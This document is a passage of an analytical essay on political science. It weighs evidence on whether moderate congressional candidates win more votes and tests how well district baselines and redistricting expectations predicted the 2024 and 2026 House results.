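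Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (March 2025) averaged its WAR scores for House incumbents by caucus. In 2018 the Blue Dogs' margins averaged 4.8 points above expectations, about five points better than the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The New Democrats, who are politically between those two groups, did slightly better than the progressives. Among Republicans, members of the moderate Main Street Partnership did almost four points better than the hard-line Freedom Caucus. The order was the same in 2020, 2022 and 2024, although by 2024 the Main Street Republicans no longer beat expectations.

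But when Split Ticket measured moderation by roll-call votes instead of caucuses, it found almost no correlation between moderation and overperformance among Democrats in its 2022 scores. The correlation among Republicans was strong. The measure was DW-NOMINATE, a standard scale that places members of Congress according to how they vote. Split Ticket distrusts the scale within the Democratic Party because it places Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a prominent progressive, closer to the center than Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader. A member who opposes her party's bills because they don't go far enough can get a similar score to one who thinks they go too far.

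This analysis covered only incumbents, so the selection problem fully applies to it. Split Ticket acknowledges that it hasn't shown moderation to be the cause, and suggests that the most ideological voters may also tend to nominate people with poor political instincts.

In August, Morris (2025) estimated in *Moderation is not a silver bullet* that moderating could have raised a House Democrat's vote share in 2024 by 1 to 1.5 points and her chance of winning by about 10 percent. Six days later, in *Data over dogma*, Morris (2025) gave the same 1 to 1.5 points as a gain in vote margin, which would make the effect half as large, with a range from an eight-point loss to a ten-point gain. Morris isn't opposed to moderates, but he thinks money, experience and a good fit with the district help a party more. Matthew Yglesias, a political writer and prominent advocate of moderation, argued that even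 a small gain is worth having.

Whether the wide range defeats Yglesias's argument depends on what the range measures. If it is a 95 percent range for how one candidate might do, it implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, which falls to about 0.7 for the average of 40 candidates whose results vary independently. A party that nominated 40 moderates could then count on most of the average gain, even though it couldn't count on a gain from any one of them. But if the range reflects doubt about whether moderation works at all, nominating more moderates wouldn't narrow it.

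### The New York Times analysis and its critics

On 20 October 2025, the New York Times published an editorial that urged Democrats to move toward the center and analyzed the 2024 congressional elections. Morris (2025), in *The New York Times is wrong about the electoral value of moderation*, put the advantage the editorial claimed for moderates at about four points. The Times counted candidates as moderate if they had support from centrist political action committees, such as those of the Blue Dogs and New Democrats, and no money from progressive or right-wing groups. It counted everyone else as non-moderate.

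Bonica checked the data and found a labeling error that had doubled the apparent effect. The Times promptly corrected the error. According to his account in Data4Democracy, moderate Democrats had run 1.4 points ahead of Harris and the other Democrats 0.6 points behind her, a difference of 2.0 points.

Bonica and Morris had two larger objections. The first was that the non-moderate group included many candidates with little or no money from political committees, who ran in districts they couldn't win and finished 1.9 points behind Harris. To show how much this mattered, Bonica compared candidates backed by progressive committees with everyone else. The progressives finished 1.4 points ahead of Harris and the others 0.4 behind, almost the same advantage the Times had found for moderates. When the comparison included only the 335 Democrats funded by political committees, the moderates' advantage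 fell to 0.99 points.

The second objection was that moderates were more likely to be well-funded incumbents. Once Bonica accounted for money and incumbency, the moderates' advantage fell to 0.24 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Jain obtained the Times's data and published his own analysis in November, in The Argument's *We checked The NYT's data. Moderates still win*. He accepted that the original comparison group was flawed and instead compared moderates with candidates backed by progressive groups, using Split Ticket's WAR scores, which adjust for incumbency and money. Moderate Democrats did nearly four points better than progressives in margin, or about two points in vote share. The 20 candidates backed by the Blue Dogs beat expectations by an average of 4.5 points of margin, nearly nine points better than the nine backed by Justice Democrats, a group that supports left-wing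 candidates.

The nine-point gap is the least reliable of these figures. It is based on only nine candidates, most of them in very Democratic districts. Judging candidates there against a fixed expectation in points can be unfair, as Bruenig argued about other comparisons. Pramila Jayapal, for example, won by 68 points in a Seattle district that Harris had carried by 78, so she got about 84 percent of the vote where Harris got 89. Jain left readers to decide whether ideology caused the differences. He made clear he wants Democrats to win the Senate and believes moderates are their best chance.

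### How much comes from the measure and how much from the controls

The table gives the estimates in points of vote share, which puts them on approximately the same scale.

| Analysis | How it identified moderates | Comparison | Gain in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonica and colleagues | Candidates' ideology scores | Races on the same ballot, 2016–2022 | 0.6 per standard deviation of the midpoint |
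| Split Ticket | Caucus | Blue Dogs and Progressive Caucus, 2018 | 2.5 |
| Split Ticket | Roll-call votes | Democratic incumbents, 2022 | Almost none |
| Morris | Ideology scores | Moderates and the median Democrat, 2024 | 0.5–1.5 |
| New York Times, corrected | Political committees | Moderates and everyone else, 2024 | 2.0 |
| Data4Democracy | Political committees | Funded candidates only, 2024 | 0.99 |
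| Data4Democracy | Political committees | The same, after adjusting for money and incumbency | 0.24 |
| The Argument | Political committees | Moderates and progressives, WAR scores, 2024 | Nearly 2 |

The choice of measure matters most clearly in Split Ticket's own work, where replacing caucuses with roll-call votes removes the Democratic advantage. Caucuses and endorsements probably capture a candidate's public image better than roll-call votes do. But a committee that wants to back winners may endorse candidates because they are already strong, and members may join a moderate caucus because they already have broad appeal. Bonica reports that a measure based on how voters saw the candidates gave the smallest advantage of any he tested, so a measure that better matches public perception doesn't necessarily show a larger advantage.

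Michael Bailey and Benjamin Reese scored the ideology of candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections from the language on their websites and social media, then compared races within the same district. According to the summary in Lewis (2025), *Changing Parties*, they found that moderates won more votes, especially in competitive races and races for governor. Their design resembles that of Bonica, Rhee and Studen, so the two studies' conclusions may differ in emphasis largely because they measured ideology differently.

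In the Times data, the advantage of moderates drops from 0.99 to 0.24 because of Bonica's controls, which include money and incumbency. Whether he was right to include them depends on why moderates have more money and more often hold office. If donors give to moderates because they are moderate, or if moderation helped them win their seats, the controls remove part of the benefit he was measuring. If moderates just happen to be established members whom donors would support anyway, the controls are necessary. Both are probably true to some extent, so the advantage in this comparison would lie between the two figures.

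A likely reason Jain's estimate is so much higher than 0.24 is that he compared moderates with progressives, while Bonica compared them with every other funded Democrat, including many in the party's mainstream. A larger ideological gap should produce a larger difference in votes. Controls can't explain the higher estimate, since Jain's scores also adjust for incumbency and money, although they barely adjust for money in close races.

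Morris's estimate of how moderates perform also depends on the replacement he compares them with, which is the sort of candidate a district's own party voters tend to nominate. In a closely divided district, that candidate would often be moderate too. Jain argues that a moderate then gets no credit for her moderation, so low scores can't show that moderation is unimportant. This objection is sound if the question is whether a party should nominate a moderate or a progressive, but it is weaker if the question is whether a particular member is a better candidate than her likely successor.

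None of these analyses can measure the effect of a whole party moving toward the center. Yglesias argues in Boston Review that voters increasingly treat House and Senate candidates as representatives of their national leaders, so the one or two points that Bonica and Jake Grumbach attribute to an individual's moderation must greatly understate the benefit of a more moderate party. His argument is plausible, but comparisons between candidates in the same year can't test it, because all of them share the same national party.

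### Candidates on the same precinct ballots

In *What Kinds of Candidates Win Elections?*, Caley and Wertheimer (2026) published their method and 51 predictions on Election Day, before anyone knew the results. They trained language models on the words in campaign websites and advertisements to estimate which House caucus each candidate sounded like. The scale for Democrats ran from the Progressive Caucus, which counted as further left, to the moderate Blue Dogs. For Republicans, it ran from the Freedom Caucus to the Main Street group.

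They then compared candidates of the same party within each precinct. If one Democrat wins a precinct 75–25 and another wins it 74–26, the first Democrat's margin is two points larger. The model combines these differences across all the precincts where the two appear on the same ballot, and includes candidates for every office from state legislator to president. It also adjusts for incumbency, for fundraising, and for states where one party usually does much better or worse in state legislative races.

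This removes the problem of hostile districts, because both candidates face the same voters, but it doesn't remove differences in talent. If skilled politicians choose moderate language, the estimated effect of moderation will still include the effect of their skill. The design also misses any effect on turnout, since a candidate who brings out more Democrats helps everyone else on the Democratic ticket.

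By 13 November, results were detailed enough to judge 46 of the 51 races, and 35 of those went as Caley and Wertheimer had predicted. If the races were independent, random guesses would be at least that accurate less than once in 3,000 attempts, but races in the same state probably share some influences. A broader statistical test also found a relationship between moderate language and votes that was unlikely to be due to chance.

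The advantage shrank by almost half in 2026. From 2020 to 2024, a typical moderate had run four or five points ahead of a typical candidate from the party's outer wing, when the two were about three standard deviations apart. If these are points of margin, like the scores themselves, the earlier gap equals 2 to 2.5 points of vote share, or about 0.75 per standard deviation. That is close to the 0.6 that Bonica and his coauthors found with different scores, although their figure refers to the midpoint between two candidates. The two teams described their findings very differently, but much of the contrast arises because one reported the effect of a three-standard-deviation difference and the other the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference.

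Caley and Wertheimer wrote that they would have preferred a different answer, because they agree with many of the candidates who scored badly. That makes it less likely that they shaped the analysis to favor moderates. They also limited their conclusion to the months before an election and didn't claim that moderation is the best way to change people's minds over many years.

### Opposing readings of the 2026 election

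*Moderates Made Democratic Majorities*, published the day after the 2026 election by the center-left advocacy group Third Way, reported that candidates endorsed by three centrist groups had captured 29 Republican House seats, 23 of them in districts Trump had carried. It also reported that the endorsed candidates' margins were on average 15 points better than Harris's. Third Way had an interest in showing that moderates win.

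An ordinary Democrat also gained about 15 points that year, since the party's national House margin was about 15.5 points better than Harris's. The 29 winners mattered to the majority because they ran in seats that could change hands, but Third Way's figure doesn't show that they were unusually popular. Its average also leaves out any moderates who ran in similar districts and lost.

Third Way's Senate comparison is more informative because it compares candidates with their party's House vote in the same state and year. Successful moderates in seven states Trump had won ran an average of five points of margin ahead of House Democrats. Three candidates further to the left, in Michigan, Minnesota and Maine, ran an average of five points behind. That second average depends heavily on Maine, where Troy Jackson ran ten points behind, while the other two candidates ran two and three points behind.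 Third Way did not adjust for incumbency, money or the strength of the opponents.

*Parties Are Electable, Not Candidates* (Bonica, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Bonica wants Democrats to campaign against corruption and considers the fight between moderates and progressives a distraction. Across ten states, he found that the vote for statewide candidates differed from the combined House vote by an average of only 1.3 points. Candidates aligned with the Democratic Socialists of America exceeded Harris's vote share by about as much as candidates endorsed by the Blue Dogs did.

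Some of the disagreement is only about units. Third Way credits James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, with running six points ahead of House Democrats, while Bonica says Talarico's strengths and his opponent's scandals moved about 3 percent of voters. These are the same result, because six points of margin equals three points of vote share. In Florida, David Jolly, a former Republican congressman running for governor as a Democrat, won a vote share 0.8 points higher than that of Angie Nixon, a Senate candidate aligned with the socialists. Third Way reports the same gap as two points of margin, after rounding.

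Florida supports Bonica's argument because two very different Democrats on the same ballot did almost equally well. His comparison of socialists with Blue Dogs is weaker. By his own account, the districts that moved most toward the Democrats were younger, more urban and more Hispanic. If socialists ran in more of those districts, some of their gain was due to the districts themselves. But Democrats already had most of the votes in such places, so their candidates had less room to improve.

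In *Ranking the Best (and Worst) Democratic Senate Candidates*, the liberal commentator Scher (2026) emphasized candidates' backgrounds over their ideology, noting that some of the strongest came from the clergy and health care rather than politics. Third Way's list of successful moderates includes a pastor, Adam Hamilton of Kansas, and a pediatrician, Annie Andrews of South Carolina. There are too few races to tell how much of their success came from their politics and how much from their professions.

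The 2026 results therefore fit a small advantage for moderates better than a large one or none. Caley and Wertheimer's analysis deserves the most weight because they committed to their predictions in advance and compared many candidates who faced the same voters.

### From votes to seats

A small gain in votes can still win seats in close districts. The table uses the invented state again, with no incumbents running, an average Party A vote of 52 percent and four-point errors. It shows what happens if moderate nominees add the same amount to Party A's share in all eight districts.

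| Extra vote share in every district | Party A's expected seats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.09 |
| 0.24 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 4.44 |
| 2 | 4.78 |

One extra point adds about a third of a seat, about 95 percent of it in Districts 3, 4, 5 and 6. The point raises Party A's chance of winning District 5 from 0.40 to 0.50 but makes no difference in District 1, where the party already expects 72 percent of the vote. A party that cares only about seats therefore has little reason to replace a progressive with a moderate in a safe district.

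The calculation assumes that Party A isn't already running moderates. Bonica points out that Democrats already run them in nearly every competitive House seat, and argues that even an advantage as large as the Times estimated wouldn't have changed the result in any competitive district in 2024. If Party A already has moderates in Districts 3, 4 and 6, nominating one in District 5 adds only 0.10 expected seats. Kenny and colleagues estimated that an extra point in every district would gain a party 7.8 House seats on the maps drawn after 2020. If being more moderate could add a point for only a quarter of the nominees in competitive districts, the gain would be about two seats.

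An incumbent's past results already include whatever she gained by being moderate, so a separate adjustment for moderation makes more sense for a newcomer. Recent evidence supports an adjustment of half a point to one point of vote share at most, unless the alternative is a candidate from the far end of the party.

Party leaders can't just nominate more moderates, because primary voters choose the nominees. Hall and Snyder found that extreme candidates did slightly better in House primaries, and Handan-Nader and her coauthors found that this advantage hadn't declined in state legislative primaries even as the penalty for extremism in general elections shrank. Fewer moderates also run in the first place, as Hall explained in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *If Moderates Are Electable, Why Are Ideologues Winning?* (2019). He thinks holding office has become less rewarding and more burdensome,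 especially for potential candidates near the center.

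## How predictions from statewide votes did in 2022, 2024 and 2026

After an election, an analyst can measure how far each baseline missed and look for the reason. The calculation subtracts the baseline from the party's House result in each district, then subtracts the average of those differences across all contested districts, which is the national swing:

Remainder = (House result − baseline) − average swing

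The remainder shows how much better or worse a party did in one district than elsewhere. Before crediting the candidate, the analyst checks whether districts in the same region or with similar voters have similar remainders, then subtracts the incumbency advantage if an incumbent was running. The rest reflects the two candidates, local events and chance.

Suppose the country swings five points of vote share toward Party A, and its incumbent in District 4 of the invented state receives 57 percent where the baseline was 48. She beat the baseline by nine points, and subtracting the national swing leaves a remainder of four. If similar districts have an average remainder of 2.5, only 1.5 points are unexplained, and a one-point incumbency advantage reduces that to half a point. District errors are typically about four points, so half a point is no evidence that she is a strong candidate.

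The comparison group should leave out the district under study, or a popular candidate will raise the average that she is measured against. That average may also include some of the incumbency advantage, if most of the similar districts have incumbents from the same party. An analyst who then subtracts the full advantage will count that part twice.

### Calling winners and getting the total right

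Two years before the 2024 election, FairVote predicted the winner of every House seat from the partisanship of the districts, and it was right in 425 of 435, or 98 percent. All 360 of its high-confidence predictions were correct. It missed nine of the 28 seats it considered toss-ups, where guessing would have missed about 14. Its only other mistake was in one of the remaining 47 seats.

A forecast can predict 98 percent of House seats correctly and still get the majority wrong. Republicans won 220 seats in 2024 and Democrats 215, so three more seats would have given Democrats a majority. A forecast with ten errors, five in each direction, would have had the right seat total. If all ten errors favored Democrats, it would have predicted a Democratic majority of 225 with the same accuracy. Most of the correct predictions are for safe seats, but control depends on a few close ones.

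The 2024 election was also a favorable test because the national House margin had moved by only about a point since 2022. A forecaster could ignore that swing and lose very little accuracy.

### Seats expected and won in 2022 and 2024

Kenny and colleagues estimate that, under the maps drawn after 2020, Democrats would win about 210 seats on average with half the national vote, and 7.8 fewer for each point below that. The table applies these estimates to 2022, using the raw national vote, and to 2024, using Split Ticket's total, which includes estimates for uncontested districts.

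| Year | Democratic vote share | Democratic seats expected | Democratic seats won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48.6 | 199 | 213 |
| 2024 | 49.0 | 202 | 215 |

Democrats won 13 or 14 more seats than expected in both 2022 and 2024. The 2022 gap is less certain, because uncontested races distort the raw vote and a one-point error in the national margin changes the expected total by about four seats. Several states also changed their maps between the two elections.

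In 2024, most of the gap came from House Democrats who won districts that Kamala Harris lost. Harris received 49.2 percent of the major-party vote, which by the same benchmark should have put her ahead in about 204 districts. She led in 205, so the benchmark described the maps well. House Democrats won ten more seats than that, the net result of winning some districts she lost and losing some she carried.

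Eric McGhee, who studies redistricting at the Public Policy Institute of California, said in *Will partisan redistricting tip Congress?* (Grossmann 2025) that Democrats won many very close races in 2024, most clearly in California. Based on the presidential vote in each district, he would have expected them to win about 39 of the state's seats on average, but they won 43. They gained three seats there by very small margins even though the party lost votes statewide.

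The Democrats' ten-seat surplus probably wasn't all luck. If district errors were independent and typically about 4.5 points, as Kenny and colleagues estimated, the national total would usually fall within four or five seats of the expected number. Ten seats is about twice that, so Democrats in close districts probably shared some advantage. The seat totals fit either Split Ticket's view that these Democrats were better candidates or Morris and Rieke's view that Trump was unusually popular for a Republican.

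A forecaster also can't correct for this by adding a dozen Democratic seats to every prediction. According to Sentinel Colorado, in 2020 Republicans won about 10 more seats than their vote share implied, and in 2016 they won about 25 more, both on the previous decade's maps.

### The 2026 result

Democrats had won 260 seats by 4 December 2026, at least 87 more than Republicans, according to Lee's *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026). No party had won as many since 1990, when Democrats took 267. Democrats had at least 257 seats on 20 November and reached 258 two days later, when Chuck Hubbard defeated the Republican incumbent Virginia Foxx in North Carolina, as PBS News reported in *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). The 260th seat was Minnesota's 1st District, where the Democrat had led by 324 votes before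 a recount. Louisiana's 5th and 6th districts still had runoffs scheduled for 12 December, according to Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026).

Democrats received 56.1 percent of the national House vote in 2026 and Republicans 42.4 percent, according to the provisional count in King (2026), *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*. That is 57 percent of the major-party vote for Democrats. Montanaro and Conley (2026), in *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years*, call the margin the widest since the period after Watergate.

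At that vote share, the benchmark predicts about 264 Democratic seats on the old maps. Axios estimated that the new maps had raised the margin Democrats needed by 1.8 points, or 0.9 points of vote share. That lowers the prediction by about seven seats to 257, three fewer than Democrats won. Some of that accuracy must be luck, because Kenny and colleagues estimated the rate of 7.8 seats per point for much closer elections, and the benchmark did worse in 2022 and 2024.

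The calculation also uses the national vote, which nobody knew before the election. Assuming no swing from the 2024 presidential vote, Democrats were ahead in 199 districts on the new maps, 61 fewer than they won in 2026. Professional forecasters expected much of the swing, but not all of it. On 20 October, Kondik (2026), in *The House*, rated 223 seats as at least leaning Democratic, 200 as at least leaning Republican and 12 as toss-ups. He thought Democrats could get close to 235, their total in 2018.

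Even if Democrats won all 12 toss-ups, they must also have won at least 25 seats that Kondik had assigned to Republicans. If those 25 were his only mistakes, he was right in 94 percent of the seats he assigned to a party. But all 25 mistakes favored Republicans, so his Democratic total would be 25 seats too low even with every toss-up counted as Democratic.

The baselines still put the districts in roughly the right order. Political Wire's *Few Republican Seats Were Safe* (2026) quotes an early Reuters count in which Republicans had not won any district that Trump carried by less than 11 points. If every district had shifted by the average of 14.8 points, Republicans would have lost every district that Trump carried by less than that, so uniform swing described the outcome fairly well once the size of the swing was known.

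### The redrawn states

Before the election, Republicans thought they could gain up to 16 seats from new maps in eight states, while Democrats hoped to gain up to six from California and Utah, according to PBS News. Many of these hopes were based on how the new districts had voted for president in 2024. The table compares how many Democratic seats Republicans targeted in three states with how many they won.

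| State | Democratic seats targeted | Targets Republicans won |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | 1 |
| Florida | 4 | 0 |
| North Carolina | 1 | 0 |

In Texas, Trump received 56 percent of the vote in 2024 and carried 27 of the 38 districts on the old map. The Texas Tribune (2025) calculated that he would have carried three more on the new map. The new lines also improved Republicans' chances in two Democratic districts he had already carried. McGhee considered three of these five targets nearly certain for Republicans and the other two much more doubtful, especially in a good year for Democrats.

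Texas Republicans won only one of the seats they targeted and lost two they already held (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026, *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation*). They went from 25 seats to 24 on a map where Trump had led in 30 districts. *How Texas Republicans’ 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short* (Birenbaum, 2026) describes the map as a failed bet on Latino voters. Trump did unusually well with them in 2024, which made some of these districts look safer than they were. The man who redrew the map said he had tried only to make the targeted seats "winnable under the right circumstances."

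Florida's governor signed a map in May 2026 designed to flip four Democratic seats. Democrats held four heavily reworked districts, while Republicans barely won several seats considered safe, according to *Democrats hold ground in redrawn U.S. House seats, but GOP avoids washout* (Roher, 2026). In North Carolina, the Democratic incumbent Don Davis kept the 1st District, the only one Republicans had targeted. Ohio Republicans had promoted their new map as giving them an edge in 12 of 15 districts, but they won seven.

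*Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron 2026) lists nine redrawn districts in these four states that the Cook Political Report rated as toss-ups or better for Democrats just before the election. Democrats won all nine, including the four toss-ups. If the toss-ups were independent coin flips, the same party would win all four one time in eight. A national swing larger than forecasters expected makes a sweep much more likely, because it moves all four districts in the same direction.

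### Whether the new maps still helped Republicans

Republicans could miss most of their targets and still benefit from the new maps, because the same swing would also have cost them seats on the old ones. In an analysis for Votebeat, a news organization that covers elections, Rakich concluded that Republicans won several more seats in 2026 than they likely would have under the 2024 maps. The new maps helped the party in Texas and Florida, but North Carolina's may have been a *dummymander*, a gerrymander that ends up helping the other party.

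Any such comparison is an estimate, because nobody voted in the old districts in 2026. An analyst can add up the 2026 House votes in each old district's precincts, but this mixes votes for different candidates. Adding the 2026 swing to each old district's 2024 presidential vote avoids that problem but will be wrong where the local swing was unusual. With either method, the analyst has to guess which incumbents would have run, and where.

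The Texas vote gives some independent support for Rakich's conclusion. The Democrat James Talarico won the Senate race by 55 percent to 43, according to ABC News' *Who won the redistricting war?* (2026), and Third Way found that his margin was six points better than that of House Democrats. That implies Democrats won the state's House vote by about six points, with roughly 53 percent of the major-party vote, yet they won only 14 of the 38 seats. The district lines clearly protected Republicans, but the old map also favored them, so this calculation can't show how much the new map added to their advantage.

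No targeted seat in Florida appears to have changed hands, so the benefit there probably came from Republicans holding seats they would have lost on the old lines. Their narrow wins in supposedly safe districts fit that explanation, but confirming it would require results for the old districts.

North Carolina Republicans made the 1st District more Republican by swapping counties with the neighboring 3rd, which became less Republican. Trump had carried the 1st by three points on the old lines, where an average shift would have given Democrats a win of about 12 points. The new lines reduced the margin of Davis, the Democratic incumbent, but he kept the seat. The map would have backfired if Republicans lost a neighboring seat they would have held on the old lines.

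Nationally, the earlier calculation that the new maps were worth about seven seats is consistent with "several." It is also close to the estimate of Harvard law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos, who told Newsweek before the election that the redrawing made Republicans favorites in roughly nine more seats. But both figures are for a much closer election, and a map drawn to withstand a five-point swing may not protect a party much against a 15-point one.

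### Three districts where the baseline missed

Trump's 2024 vote predicted Republican wins in North Carolina's 1st District, Ohio's 9th and Texas's 28th, but Democratic incumbents won all three. The table gives margins, not vote shares. The Trump margins for the first two districts come from the Daily Caller News Foundation. The House results are Cameron's election-night figures, which late ballots may have changed slightly. The Texas row rests only on the assumption that Trump was ahead, so its last two columns are minimums.

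| District | Trump's 2024 margin | Democratic margin in 2026 | Shift to Democrats | After subtracting 14.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 14.4 | −0.4 |
| Ohio 9 | Almost 11 | 5.4 | About 16 | About 1.5 |
| Texas 28 | Above 0 | 36.2 | Over 36 | Over 21 |

**North Carolina's 1st.** The national swing explains this miss almost completely. A Democrat with an average shift would have won by 2.8 points, and Davis won by 2.4. An incumbent might be expected to do about two points better than a newcomer, but Davis didn't. He may have had less of an advantage in Beaufort, Carteret and Pamlico counties, whose voters he had never represented. Or he may have had the full advantage and lost votes for another reason, such as a strong opponent or a smaller swing in eastern North Carolina. The district total doesn't show which explanation is right.

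**Ohio's 9th.** Marcy Kaptur gained slightly more than average, and a normal incumbency advantage would be enough to explain the difference. The rest of Ohio moved by a similar amount. Trump had carried the state by about 11 points, and the Democrat Sherrod Brown won its 2026 Senate race by about five. Both margins were nearly the same as those in Kaptur's district.

Kaptur had looked much stronger in 2024, when she beat the same opponent, Derek Merrin, by less than a point in her old district, which Trump carried by almost seven. Her margin there was about seven points better than Harris's. She may have lost some of her personal support when the state changed her district. But her remainder would shrink even if she was as popular as before, because many Trump voters had already voted for her in 2024 and couldn't switch to her again, while other Democrats were winning such voters for the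 first time.

Henry Cuellar's district, Texas's 28th, shifted by more than 36 points, and the national swing explains less than half of that. Hispanic voters moved 30 points, twice as far as all voters, in the analysis quoted by Political Wire. If they cast about 11 percent of the national vote, everyone else moved about 13 points, and a district where 80 percent of voters are Hispanic would shift by about 27. That leaves at least nine points of the district's shift, and incumbency probably accounts for only about two of them.

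Vicente Gonzalez, another Democratic incumbent, won the 34th District by 15.8 points, 20 fewer than Cuellar. Like Cuellar's district, the 34th is in South Texas, is heavily Hispanic and voted for Trump in 2024. Since both incumbents faced the same national conditions, the candidates are the most likely explanation for much of the gap, although the two districts may have had different baselines or local swings. It is impossible to tell from Cuellar's margin whether he was unusually popular or his opponent, Tano Tijerina, was unusually weak.

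In the 35th District, which had no incumbent, the Democrat Johnny Garcia won by 14.8 points, only one point less than Gonzalez. Similarly, in Florida, the Democratic incumbents Kathy Castor and Jared Moskowitz won their redrawn districts by 5.3 and 4.6 points, and Pia Dandiya won an open seat by 3.8. These gaps are about the size that a small incumbency advantage would produce, but even a two-point difference between the districts' baselines could create or hide them.

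Precinct results could help explain Cuellar's margin, because Talarico was on the same ballots. If Talarico also won the 28th by more than 30 points, the district's voters had moved toward Democrats in general. If Talarico won it by about 15, most of the rest of Cuellar's lead came from factors specific to the House race.
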